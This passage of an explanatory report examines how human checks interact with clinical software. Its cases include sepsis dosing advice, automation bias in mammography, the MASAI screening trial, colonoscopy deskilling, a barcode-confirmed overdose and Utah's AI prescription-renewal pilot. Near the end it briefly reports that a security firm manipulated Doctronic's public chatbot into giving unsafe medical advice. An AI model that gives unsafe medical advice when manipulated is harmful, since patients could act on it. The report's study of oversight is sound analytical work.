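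One group of critics objected that the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors for patients whose blood pressure was normal. The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that doctors vary greatly in when they start these drugs. They conceded that the program could have learned some wrong decisions and said it was not ready for clinical use.

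### Sudden changes of dose

Yan Jia and colleagues at the University of York looked for hazards in this kind of system by working through how doctors and nurses would use it. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), which describes a simplified computer model of sepsis treatment, cites their finding that a program that considers only the patient's current state may recommend many sudden changes in vasopressor dose. Clinicians normally adjust the dose gradually because sudden changes can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. Someone checking each dose separately might overlook a dangerous change from one dose to the next.

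For example, a slight drop in blood pressure can move a patient from one of the program's states to a neighbouring one where the best dose is much higher. Each recommendation may be defensible by itself, but the program cannot account for the jump between them if its states do not include the dose the patient is already receiving.

The York team turned this hazard into a safety requirement and redesigned their learning model to limit sudden changes. Designers can do this by, for example, including the previous dose in the model's input, penalising large changes during training or capping how much the dose can change at once. A cap is easier to verify than a learned preference for small changes, but it could delay treatment for a patient who suddenly needs much more of the drug.

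Ordinary practice already protects against such jumps in dose. Doctors in intensive care usually prescribe a target blood pressure, and the bedside nurse adjusts the dose gradually to reach it. A program that recommends a specific dose bypasses this step. Even with the same nurse at the same pump, the hospital might lose much of the protection if the nurse's task changes from watching the patient's response to entering a number.

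### Unsafe advice in a simulator

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran, Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College tested whether doctors would reject dangerous recommendations. They put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. The doctor examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, then saw the machine's recommendation. The researchers had written the six recommendations, two of which were unsafe and involved extreme doses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. After seeing each recommendation, the doctor could revise the doses, ask for a senior opinion and say whether they would stop the machine from giving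 its recommended treatment automatically.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that also counts doctors who only asked for senior help and did not stop the treatment. Festor and colleagues reasonably assume that a senior doctor would usually reject the unsafe advice, but one is less certain to be available at night.

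The doctors alone therefore let through about one unsafe recommendation in six. That is a little worse than the one failure in ten that engineers typically assume for an operator at a fuel depot, and conditions in the simulator were favourable in several ways:

- The doctors had no time pressure or other patients to look after.
- They knew that nobody had yet tested the system on real patients.
- A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so they had good reason to stay alert.
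- The unsafe doses were extreme. When the doctors chose doses for the same patient, they varied widely, so a moderate error might look like a colleague's preference.

Choosing their own doses first probably also helped the doctors, because it gave them an independent dose to compare with the machine's. In a busy unit, a doctor might see the recommendation before examining the patient and so be more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Even in the simulator, the doctors changed their prescriptions in 46% of cases after seeing the advice.

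Stopping safe advice can also harm patients. Suppose that 1 recommendation in 100 is unsafe and that doctors behave as they did in the simulator. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Few of these 287 refusals would harm anyone, since doctors can reasonably prefer different doses. But if the machine's advice were better than usual care, the refusals would deprive many patients of its benefits.

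Explanations shown beside the machine's recommendations did not seem to help doctors detect unsafe ones. The 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data looked at the machine's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations or go back to the chart and monitor. They may not have needed to, having just examined the patient, but the result gives little support to the idea that an explanation will expose a bad recommendation.

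After seeing unsafe advice, doctors asked for a second opinion in 57% of cases, up from 40% before any advice. Junior doctors were slightly less likely than senior ones to stop the treatment themselves, but they made up for this by asking for a second opinion much more often. However, each doctor faced one scenario in which the nurse argued for the unsafe advice, and two junior doctors gave in. Two people are too few for a reliable rate, but doctors could find it hard to refuse the machine's advice on a ward where everyone else trusts it.

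### Accountability for the advice

Hospitals normally hold the doctor who prescribes a drug accountable for the decision. In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) use the AI Clinician, a program that recommends sepsis treatment, to show why this is harder when the doctor follows software's advice. People usually deserve blame for a decision only if they had enough control over it and understood what they were doing. A doctor who follows the program's recommendation has less control and less understanding, because the doctor cannot tell how the program reached it.

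If doctors refused all advice that seemed wrong, they would stay in control, but there would be little reason to have the software. The AI Clinician's developers hope it can improve on what doctors do now, which is possible only where its recommendations differ from what doctors would choose. In those cases, the doctor has to decide whether the recommendation is a better treatment or a mistake.

Clinicians may not learn from experience whether the advice is good, either. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that the effect of a treatment on an individual sepsis patient is "largely unknowable", since some patients die despite good care and others survive poor care. An intensive care doctor might therefore follow bad advice for years without being able to identify any patient it harmed, whereas a pilot who follows bad advice usually finds out.

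A sensible reply is that doctors already prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs help. Most of the clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed about TREWS took a similar view. They did not feel they needed to understand the software's calculations, but they wanted to know which patients it had learned from and whether anyone had tested it on patients like theirs. This seems partly right. A good trial would justify using the AI Clinician in general, but it would not show whether a particular patient is an exception, and the doctor would have to answer for that judgement.

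Habli, Lawton and Porter argue that anyone assessing responsibility should also consider the developers and safety engineers. Developers choose the training records and the reward, and hospitals choose the threshold and the number of staff who respond. A doctor at the bedside cannot correct those decisions. But Habli and his co-authors accept that none of these people fully meets the usual conditions for blame, because developers cannot foresee every recommendation that a trained program will make.

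*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, finds that legal liability, the clinician's duties, the hospital's oversight and the supplier's obligations are all poorly specified. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a psychiatrist expects to be held liable for following wrong AI advice "because I am the clinician of record", but cannot say what the hospital or the software company would owe.

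Doctors may also find it harder to refuse the software's advice in future. Several of the TREWS clinicians worried that regulators would use such systems to standardise care, even where the clinician at the bedside disagreed. Doctors would still officially be the safeguard against the software's mistakes, but they would have to justify overruling it every time.

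## Breast screening: what happens to the second reader

In breast screening, one person traditionally checks another's work. In many countries, two radiologists examine every mammogram (a breast X-ray), and each decides whether the woman needs further tests. If they disagree, they discuss the scan or ask a third radiologist to decide. European guidelines recommend this practice, called double reading.

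Having a second radiologist read each scan takes a lot of skilled time. Radiologists in Germany's programme interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Sweden invites about a million women a year and has too few breast radiologists, ecancer reported in 2023. Since most scans are normal and the second radiologist usually has nothing to add, software seems an obvious candidate to do the second reading.

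A second radiologist protects women because the two readers make partly different mistakes. One may see a faint tumour that the other overlooks at the end of a long session. But both read the same image and have learned to look for the same signs, so they are not fully independent safeguards, and both can miss a tumour hidden by dense tissue. Germany's programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016 despite double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

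### Three ways to add software

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 publications, groups the possible arrangements into three types, which differ in what protection remains when the software misses a cancer.

| What the software does | People who read each scan | If the software misses a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Marks suspicious areas for both readers | Two | Both readers see an image without a mark |
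| Replaces one reader | One | The other reader can still find it, without having seen the software's answer |
| Sorts scans by risk | One for most scans, two for the riskiest | Only one person reads the scan, and may know that its score was low |

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested replacing one of the two readers with a program. Two radiologists and the program each read the scans of about 55,000 women, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readers on the same women. The radiologists could not see the program's results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist and the program together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. The program alone found 2% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance.

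This is good evidence for using software as an independent second reader. It is weaker evidence for removing people altogether, because radiologists still met to decide whether to call a woman back when the program flagged her scan.

### The automation bias experiment

Many programs show their answer to the radiologist, who may then be swayed by it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured this automation bias by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what they were told was an AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks.

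The researchers controlled the suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, explains that the suggested category was correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. It was wrong for 12 of the next 40. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

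| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestions were correct, the novices did almost as well as the experts. When they were wrong, the experts gave the correct rating less than half the time and the novices a fifth of the time. The novices also rated the system's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Someone with so little confidence is unlikely to overrule a system that seems nearly perfect, although this one gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 50 scans.

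These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the same doctors would have done with no suggestion. Wrong categories also don't always mean missed cancers, since some of the planted errors made a scan look more suspicious than it was, which would lead to unnecessary tests. Real screening software should make fewer errors than this. That would harm fewer women, but it might make each error harder to catch, as with other reliable automation.

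Experience may offer more protection in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans on which software had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the software, but only 7 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases. The study had too few readers to establish that experts are unaffected, and it tested false alarms rather than missed disease.

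### What happens when both readers see the answer

Double reading depends on the second radiologist being able to disagree with the first. If both have seen the same wrong suggestion from the software, they are more likely to make the same mistake. When they do, there is no disagreement to prompt a discussion, and the case does not get a third opinion.

The figures for very experienced readers give a rough idea of the effect. When the software's suggestion was wrong, they gave an incorrect rating 54.5% of the time. Even if nothing but the suggestion linked their errors, two such readers would both be wrong on about 30% of those scans (0.545²). When the suggestion was right, the same calculation gives about 3%. The pair's accuracy now depends largely on whether the software is right, although two readers can be wrong in different ways and still discuss the scan.

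A radiologist can also make a judgement first and see the software's answer afterwards. This preserves a record of their first judgement but doesn't prevent them from deferring to the software. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists worked in this order and gave reasons for any changes. They sometimes changed a rating because the software had drawn attention to something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the software.

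In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies caution against assuming that a person and a program will catch each other's errors. They also note the opposite danger, that radiologists may reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Even so, software that shows its answer can do more good than harm overall. In the AI-STREAM study in South Korea, where a single radiologist reads each scan, radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with software and 5.01 without it, and they did not call back significantly more women. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows what happens when software is wrong, but only a study of ordinary screening can show whether that happens often enough to outweigh the benefits.

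### The MASAI trial

The strongest such study is a Swedish trial called MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to ordinary double reading or to reading with software. The software, Transpara, uses machine learning. ScreenPoint Medical (2024), its manufacturer, has reprinted the summary of the first results, which gives the rules for the software group:

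1. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer.
2. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see every score, as well as marks on suspicious areas in scans that scored 8 to 10.

MASAI used software to sort the scans and also showed the software's answer to the readers. This made the readers less independent of the software than they were in ScreenTrustCAD, and most women's scans were read by one person instead of two.

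The researchers knew that detection might fall as a result. Healthcare in Europe reports that they set a minimum of three cancers found per 1,000 women, compared with about five in the existing programme. That limit was lenient, since it would have allowed a fall of nearly 40%. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, an early safety analysis of about 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it.

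In the full trial, the figures were 6.4 with the software and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%, with no significant rise in false alarms. Radiologists in the software group did 44.2% less reading. If ordinary screening takes two readings per woman, the software group had about 1.1, so only one person looked at the scans of the great majority of women.

### Cancers found between screening rounds

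Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that the new check is better. Software might help radiologists find more small, slow-growing tumours while they miss more dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not found at screening but diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

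| | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers with larger or more advanced tumours | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity: share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin, in this case 20%. Interval cancers were 12% less common with software, but there were so few cases that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. Because 18% is below 20%, the software passed. Even an 18% increase would mean about one additional interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

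The same range means the trial did not show a reduction. A press release carried by ecancer said the software "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. But *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 paper by an expert panel, notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant.

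Radiologists with software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer cancers appeared afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, so those women gained an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Both kinds raise measured sensitivity. The expert panel thinks the gain is real because most of the additional cancers were invasive, though they were also small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up is needed to establish how many belong in each group.

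Among these cases, MASAI is still the best evidence that a redesigned check can match the old one, and perhaps improve on it, with much less human work. The designers kept the second reader for the scans most likely to contain cancer, and the software still examined all the others. The radiologists could see the software's scores throughout, so the results already include the effect of any automation bias.

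### What MASAI did not test

The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Norwegian researchers ran that version on old scans, and it gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. Under MASAI's rules, the other 12.9% would have gone to a single reader. The newer version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5%, which suggests that it would sort scans better. But both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, so the upgrade may do little for the tumours that radiologists already miss. A hospital that installs the newer version is assuming, reasonably, that it works at least as well as the one the trial tested.

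The trial tested sorting and marking together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. A hospital that adopts the sorting but hides the scores, or shows the scores without the sorting, cannot assume it will get the same outcome. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or test what would happen if a new X-ray machine produced images that the software scored inaccurately.

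A trial that enrolled women over 20 months could not show how working this way for a decade affects radiologists. If most scans have only one human reader, that reader's ability matters more than before.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

Some of the first evidence on this question comes from another kind of screening, colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

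In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced machine-learning software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy. As part of a trial, they used it on some days and not on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared how 19 experienced doctors performed in the three months before the software arrived with how they performed on the days without it in roughly the three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre.

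| Period | Software | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Not yet introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. It fell at all four centres. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the marks and searched less carefully without them. This has some support from an earlier laboratory study, in which doctors' eyes moved around the image less when software was helping.

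If that is right, trials may have exaggerated the software's benefits. Data from only the months after its introduction would suggest that it raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but would not show that the doctors had done better before they had it. Zhou (2025) replies in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that this is hard to establish for other trials without checking whether their doctors had used the software before. In MASAI, double reading found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, the same rate as in the programme before the trial, so there is little sign of the problem there.

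### Objections to the before-and-after comparison

The doctors and centres stayed the same, but the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer growths for that reason alone. He also doubted that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

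The detection rate on days with the software strengthens this objection. If the software helps as much as many trials have found, detection on those days should have risen above the original 28.4%. It was slightly lower, as one would expect if heavier workloads or different patients had reduced detection on all days. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a drop, but they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, and a few minutes less per patient could explain much of the drop.

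Much of the fall also came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. The two centres with the highest rates at the start fell furthest, and an unusually good few months tends to be followed by more ordinary ones, with or without software. In a reply printed with a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), the researchers said their study generated hypotheses that needed proper trials.

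A later Norwegian trial suggests otherwise. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after it was taken away. They measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% in the three phases. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, that final rate was no different from their starting rate.

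This trial also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, and newer doctors might have improved over two years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. But together the two studies make a permanent loss of skill after a few months of use look unlikely. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish doctors may have shown a temporary effect, because they were still using the software on other days.

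### If people are the fallback

A temporary effect can still be dangerous. When software fails without warning, the doctors who take over were using it the day before, like those in Poland, and have not had months to readjust, as those in Norway had. Catherine Menon, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre, gave a cyberattack as an example of how doctors might suddenly have to work without the software.

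The harm from software failures depends on how often they happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors find growths in 28% of patients before they have software, 34% with it, and 22% when it fails after they have grown used to it. If the software works on 95 days out of 100, the average is 33.4%, well above the original 28%. The software would have to be unavailable more than half the time before patients as a group were worse off. Patients who come on the other five days are worse off, but the hospital could rebook many of them.

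The calculation assumes that somebody notices the failure. Software that keeps running but has stopped recognising one kind of growth could go on missing it for months, and only the doctor could find out. A doctor who has become used to waiting for the marks would struggle to do so. Experience gained before the software arrived is most valuable here, and doctors who train with the software from the start may never acquire that experience.

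Breast screening faces a shortage of radiologists' time as well as a possible loss of skill. If a clinic using MASAI's method lost its software and returned to double reading, its radiologists would have almost 80% more reading to do. The clinic could manage this for a few days, because reading a mammogram is less urgent than treating sepsis. It would be much harder if the clinic had cut its staff to match the lighter workload.

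van de Sande and colleagues see some change in doctors' skills as acceptable. A doctor who spends less effort spotting growths might spend more on inspecting the whole bowel, which the software cannot do. They recommend that hospitals measure detection with and without software separately, and schedule regular work or simulator practice with it switched off. Bainbridge proposed much the same for control room operators in 1983.

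If the software helps, clinicians are more likely to miss a growth during practice without it. Radiologists can largely avoid this risk because a mammogram stays on file. They can read it unaided and then check the software's assessment before anyone tells the woman the result.

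## Prescriptions: checks that all read the same electronic order

Many checks on a prescription compare the medicine with what the doctor ordered, so if the order is wrong, the medicine can pass every one of them. In breast screening, by contrast, the second radiologist examines the scan itself, so a mistake in the first one's reading does not carry over.

In a hospital, a prescription traditionally passes through five people's hands, and any of them can question the dose.

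| Person | What they can compare the dose with |
|---|---|
| Doctor who prescribes | The patient's illness, weight and test results |
| Pharmacist who reviews the order | Usual doses and the patient's other medicines |
| Dispenser who counts the tablets | The size of an ordinary order |
| Nurse who gives them | The patient's condition and the doses that nurse normally gives |
| Patient who swallows them | What they took last time |

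Hospitals have automated several of these jobs because handwriting is hard to read and tired people miscount. But a dispenser who has to fetch a second bottle to fill one order may start to wonder whether the order is right, and a machine that takes over the counting usually doesn't replace that check.

### An order for 38½ tablets

In 2013, a hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy, Pablo Garcia, about 39 antibiotic tablets at once instead of one. Robert Wachter, who headed hospital medicine there, reconstructed the case in a book and a series of articles, *The Overdose*. He told UCSF (2015) that the error happened in a "completely wired environment".

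The doctor, Jenny Lucca, wanted Garcia to have 160 milligrams of the antibiotic's main ingredient, the amount in one tablet. She typed 160, but the ordering screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Garcia weighed 38.6 kg, so the computer multiplied:

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

6,176 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.6 tablets

The computer rounded this to 38½ tablets. The order then went through the following steps:

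1. The software warned that the dose was too high, and Lucca dismissed the warning.
2. A pharmacist also dismissed a warning and approved the order.
3. The pharmacy's robot collected 38½ tablets, packed them with barcodes and put them on half a dozen plastic rings, as the technology blog Rough Type describes.
4. The nurse, Brooke Levitt, thought the dose looked large. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and scanned a barcode instead. The scan confirmed the number. She wondered whether Garcia was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets.
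5. Garcia swallowed them all. He later felt numbness and tingling all over his body and then had a seizure, but he recovered.

The robot and the scanner both worked. The robot packed the number of tablets in the order, and the scanner correctly reported that they matched it. Barcode scanning catches mistakes that people make after the order is placed, such as putting the wrong drug in a bin or taking a cup to the wrong bed. It cannot catch a mistake in the order itself, because it checks the tablets against that order. The robot relied on the same order, so the two were not independent checks against that kind of mistake.

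The scanner may even have made things worse. Levitt's doubt came from her own sense of what a dose looks like, and it was the last independent check before the dose reached the patient. The scan showed her the same wrong number that had caused her doubt. Without a scanner, she might have felt she had to interrupt somebody.

The dose warning was the only automatic check with outside information. It compared the order with the usual dose, and it was right, but staff saw so many other alerts that they had stopped paying attention to it. O'Reilly's *The Doctor*, a chapter from Wachter's book, describes alerts as a constant nuisance to Lucca. Even giving a feverish child Tylenol every four hours set one off. The same alert fatigue affects sepsis software. Levitt did pay attention to another check, but it had no outside information.

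In its own analysis, summarised in KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), the hospital also blamed an overly complex ordering program, a busy pharmacy, a nurse working on an unfamiliar floor and a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning the computer. Telecare Aware's *Weekend Must Read* quotes Wachter as saying that the process "never could have happened in the age of paper". He is probably right about this error, since somebody would have had to count out the tablets, but paper orders caused many other errors.

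All of this automation followed fixed rules, and none of it involved artificial intelligence. The lesson still applies to AI because it concerns where a check gets its information. A more capable program that reads only the order will also find that 38½ tablets match it. Better software could use the patient's age, weight and earlier prescriptions to judge whether an order is plausible. Somebody would still have to act on the warning, unless the software could block a dose dozens of times the usual one until a second doctor confirmed it. Few genuine orders are that large, so the delays would be small.

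### Utah's renewal pilot

Patients usually have to ask a doctor to renew a prescription that has run out. Utah is testing software that is eventually meant to make most renewal decisions without a doctor. Doctronic, a New York company that runs an online clinic, makes the software, which combines generative AI (machine learning that can hold a conversation) with checks against drug databases. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the law does not normally allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

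The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the software to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the medicine, but not to start a new drug or change a dose. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The list of about 190 medicines includes birth control and common treatments for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

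A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the name, drug and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a national network that holds records of prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a doctor.
3. It asks why the patient takes the medicine, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and overdue tests.
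4. It sends the renewal to a pharmacy, or refers the patient to a doctor if the case is complicated or the information conflicts.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic doctor. Human review shrinks as the pilot advances:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
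| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Early headlines about AI renewing prescriptions without doctors were premature. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in Phase One about seven months after its January launch. It also says the company will sample only 10% of cases in Phase Two, much less than the signed agreement requires.

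Checking renewals for 250 patients is enough to expose common mistakes but not rare ones. If 1 renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, doctors who check one renewal per patient have a 78% chance of seeing no dangerous ones (0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). Over the first two phases, which cover 1,250 patients, the chance is still 29%.

### What a bottle and a pharmacy record leave out

Together, the photograph and the Surescripts record make it hard to obtain a medicine that nobody prescribed. But both derive from the original prescription, so both will confirm it even if it no longer suits the patient.

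The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges this. A full medical record may contain blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, allergies and notes from recent visits, none of which Surescripts reliably holds. A doctor may have stopped a medicine at the last appointment while the prescription remains active in the pharmacy data. Unless the patient mentions the change, the bottle will match the record, much as the tablets matched the order at UCSF.

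Doctronic adds another layer of AI that monitors conversations for risky behaviour and emergencies, according to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026). This layer may catch a bad inference from what the patient said, but it cannot supply a blood test result the patient never mentioned.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On 20 April, it recommended suspending the system immediately, arguing that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients might otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, which answered the board's concern about Phase One but not about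 the later phases.

The memorandum's better reply is that ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's description. Doctors commonly approve them from a queue, with little review of recent tests. Online clinics renew medicines for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah already lets a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Software that asks every patient about side effects could well be an improvement on a hurried doctor clicking through a queue.

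The memorandum also concedes the limits of this comparison. An emergency doctor without records can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember the patient. Past tests and readings matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free video appointment, but let them refuse both. A strict requirement would have excluded many people who lack a regular doctor, as 22% of adults in Utah do by one estimate.

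The office proposed stricter measures for some drugs, including removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before every refill, see a doctor at about 90 days and have current blood tests on file. Those taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would also need a blood test and a visit. These requirements probably protect patients more than a second review of the same conversation would, because they add new information.

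### What the first results measured

The state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

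Scaled to 1,000 requests, though the real sample was small, the results look like this:

| Software's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
| Refer to a doctor | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Referral was overly cautious | 87 |

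The 97% figure is generous, because a second doctor could approve a renewal that the first had questioned, but no second doctor checked the 655 that the first had approved. The doctors also worked for Doctronic. More fundamentally, they judged each renewal using the information the software had gathered. They could notice that a blood test was missing, and in 9% of cases they asked for more information, but they could not notice a diagnosis that nobody had mentioned. The high agreement is therefore good evidence that the software reasons much like a doctor with the same facts, but weaker evidence that those facts are sufficient.

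The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. The rate of agreement between doctors is a fair standard for judging the software's reasoning.

The 22 renewals that neither doctor approved matter most for Phase Three, when at least nine in ten renewals would go out without a doctor seeing them. Those 22 renewals may not have been dangerous. According to the pilot's public page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the disagreements reported in the early months carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which should be more informative than the company's own reviews if the evaluators can see patients' full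 records.

An outside security firm also manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into giving unsafe medical advice. The company and the state replied that the Utah system is separate, takes medicines from the patient's records and cannot change a dose, whatever the chatbot writes. The security firm told MedCity News that it could neither prove nor disprove their account. If the company's description is accurate, these limits are well designed, because they do not depend on the chatbot giving safe answers.

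### Who can still question a renewal

Most of the old chain survives on paper in Utah, but only some of it can supply what the software lacks.

| Link | Still there? | Information the software did not use | Time to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prescriber | Not needed for each renewal | Tests, examinations, notes | None, unless somebody asks |
| Doctronic's doctor | Yes in Phase One, then afterwards or by sample | Little, unless the doctor requests it | Yes at first, less as reviews shrink |
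| Pharmacist | Yes | The patient in person, local knowledge | Often very little |
| Dispenser | Yes | Almost none | Little |
| Nurse | Usually absent at home | None | None |
| Patient | Yes | How they feel, what a doctor last told them | Yes, if they know it matters |

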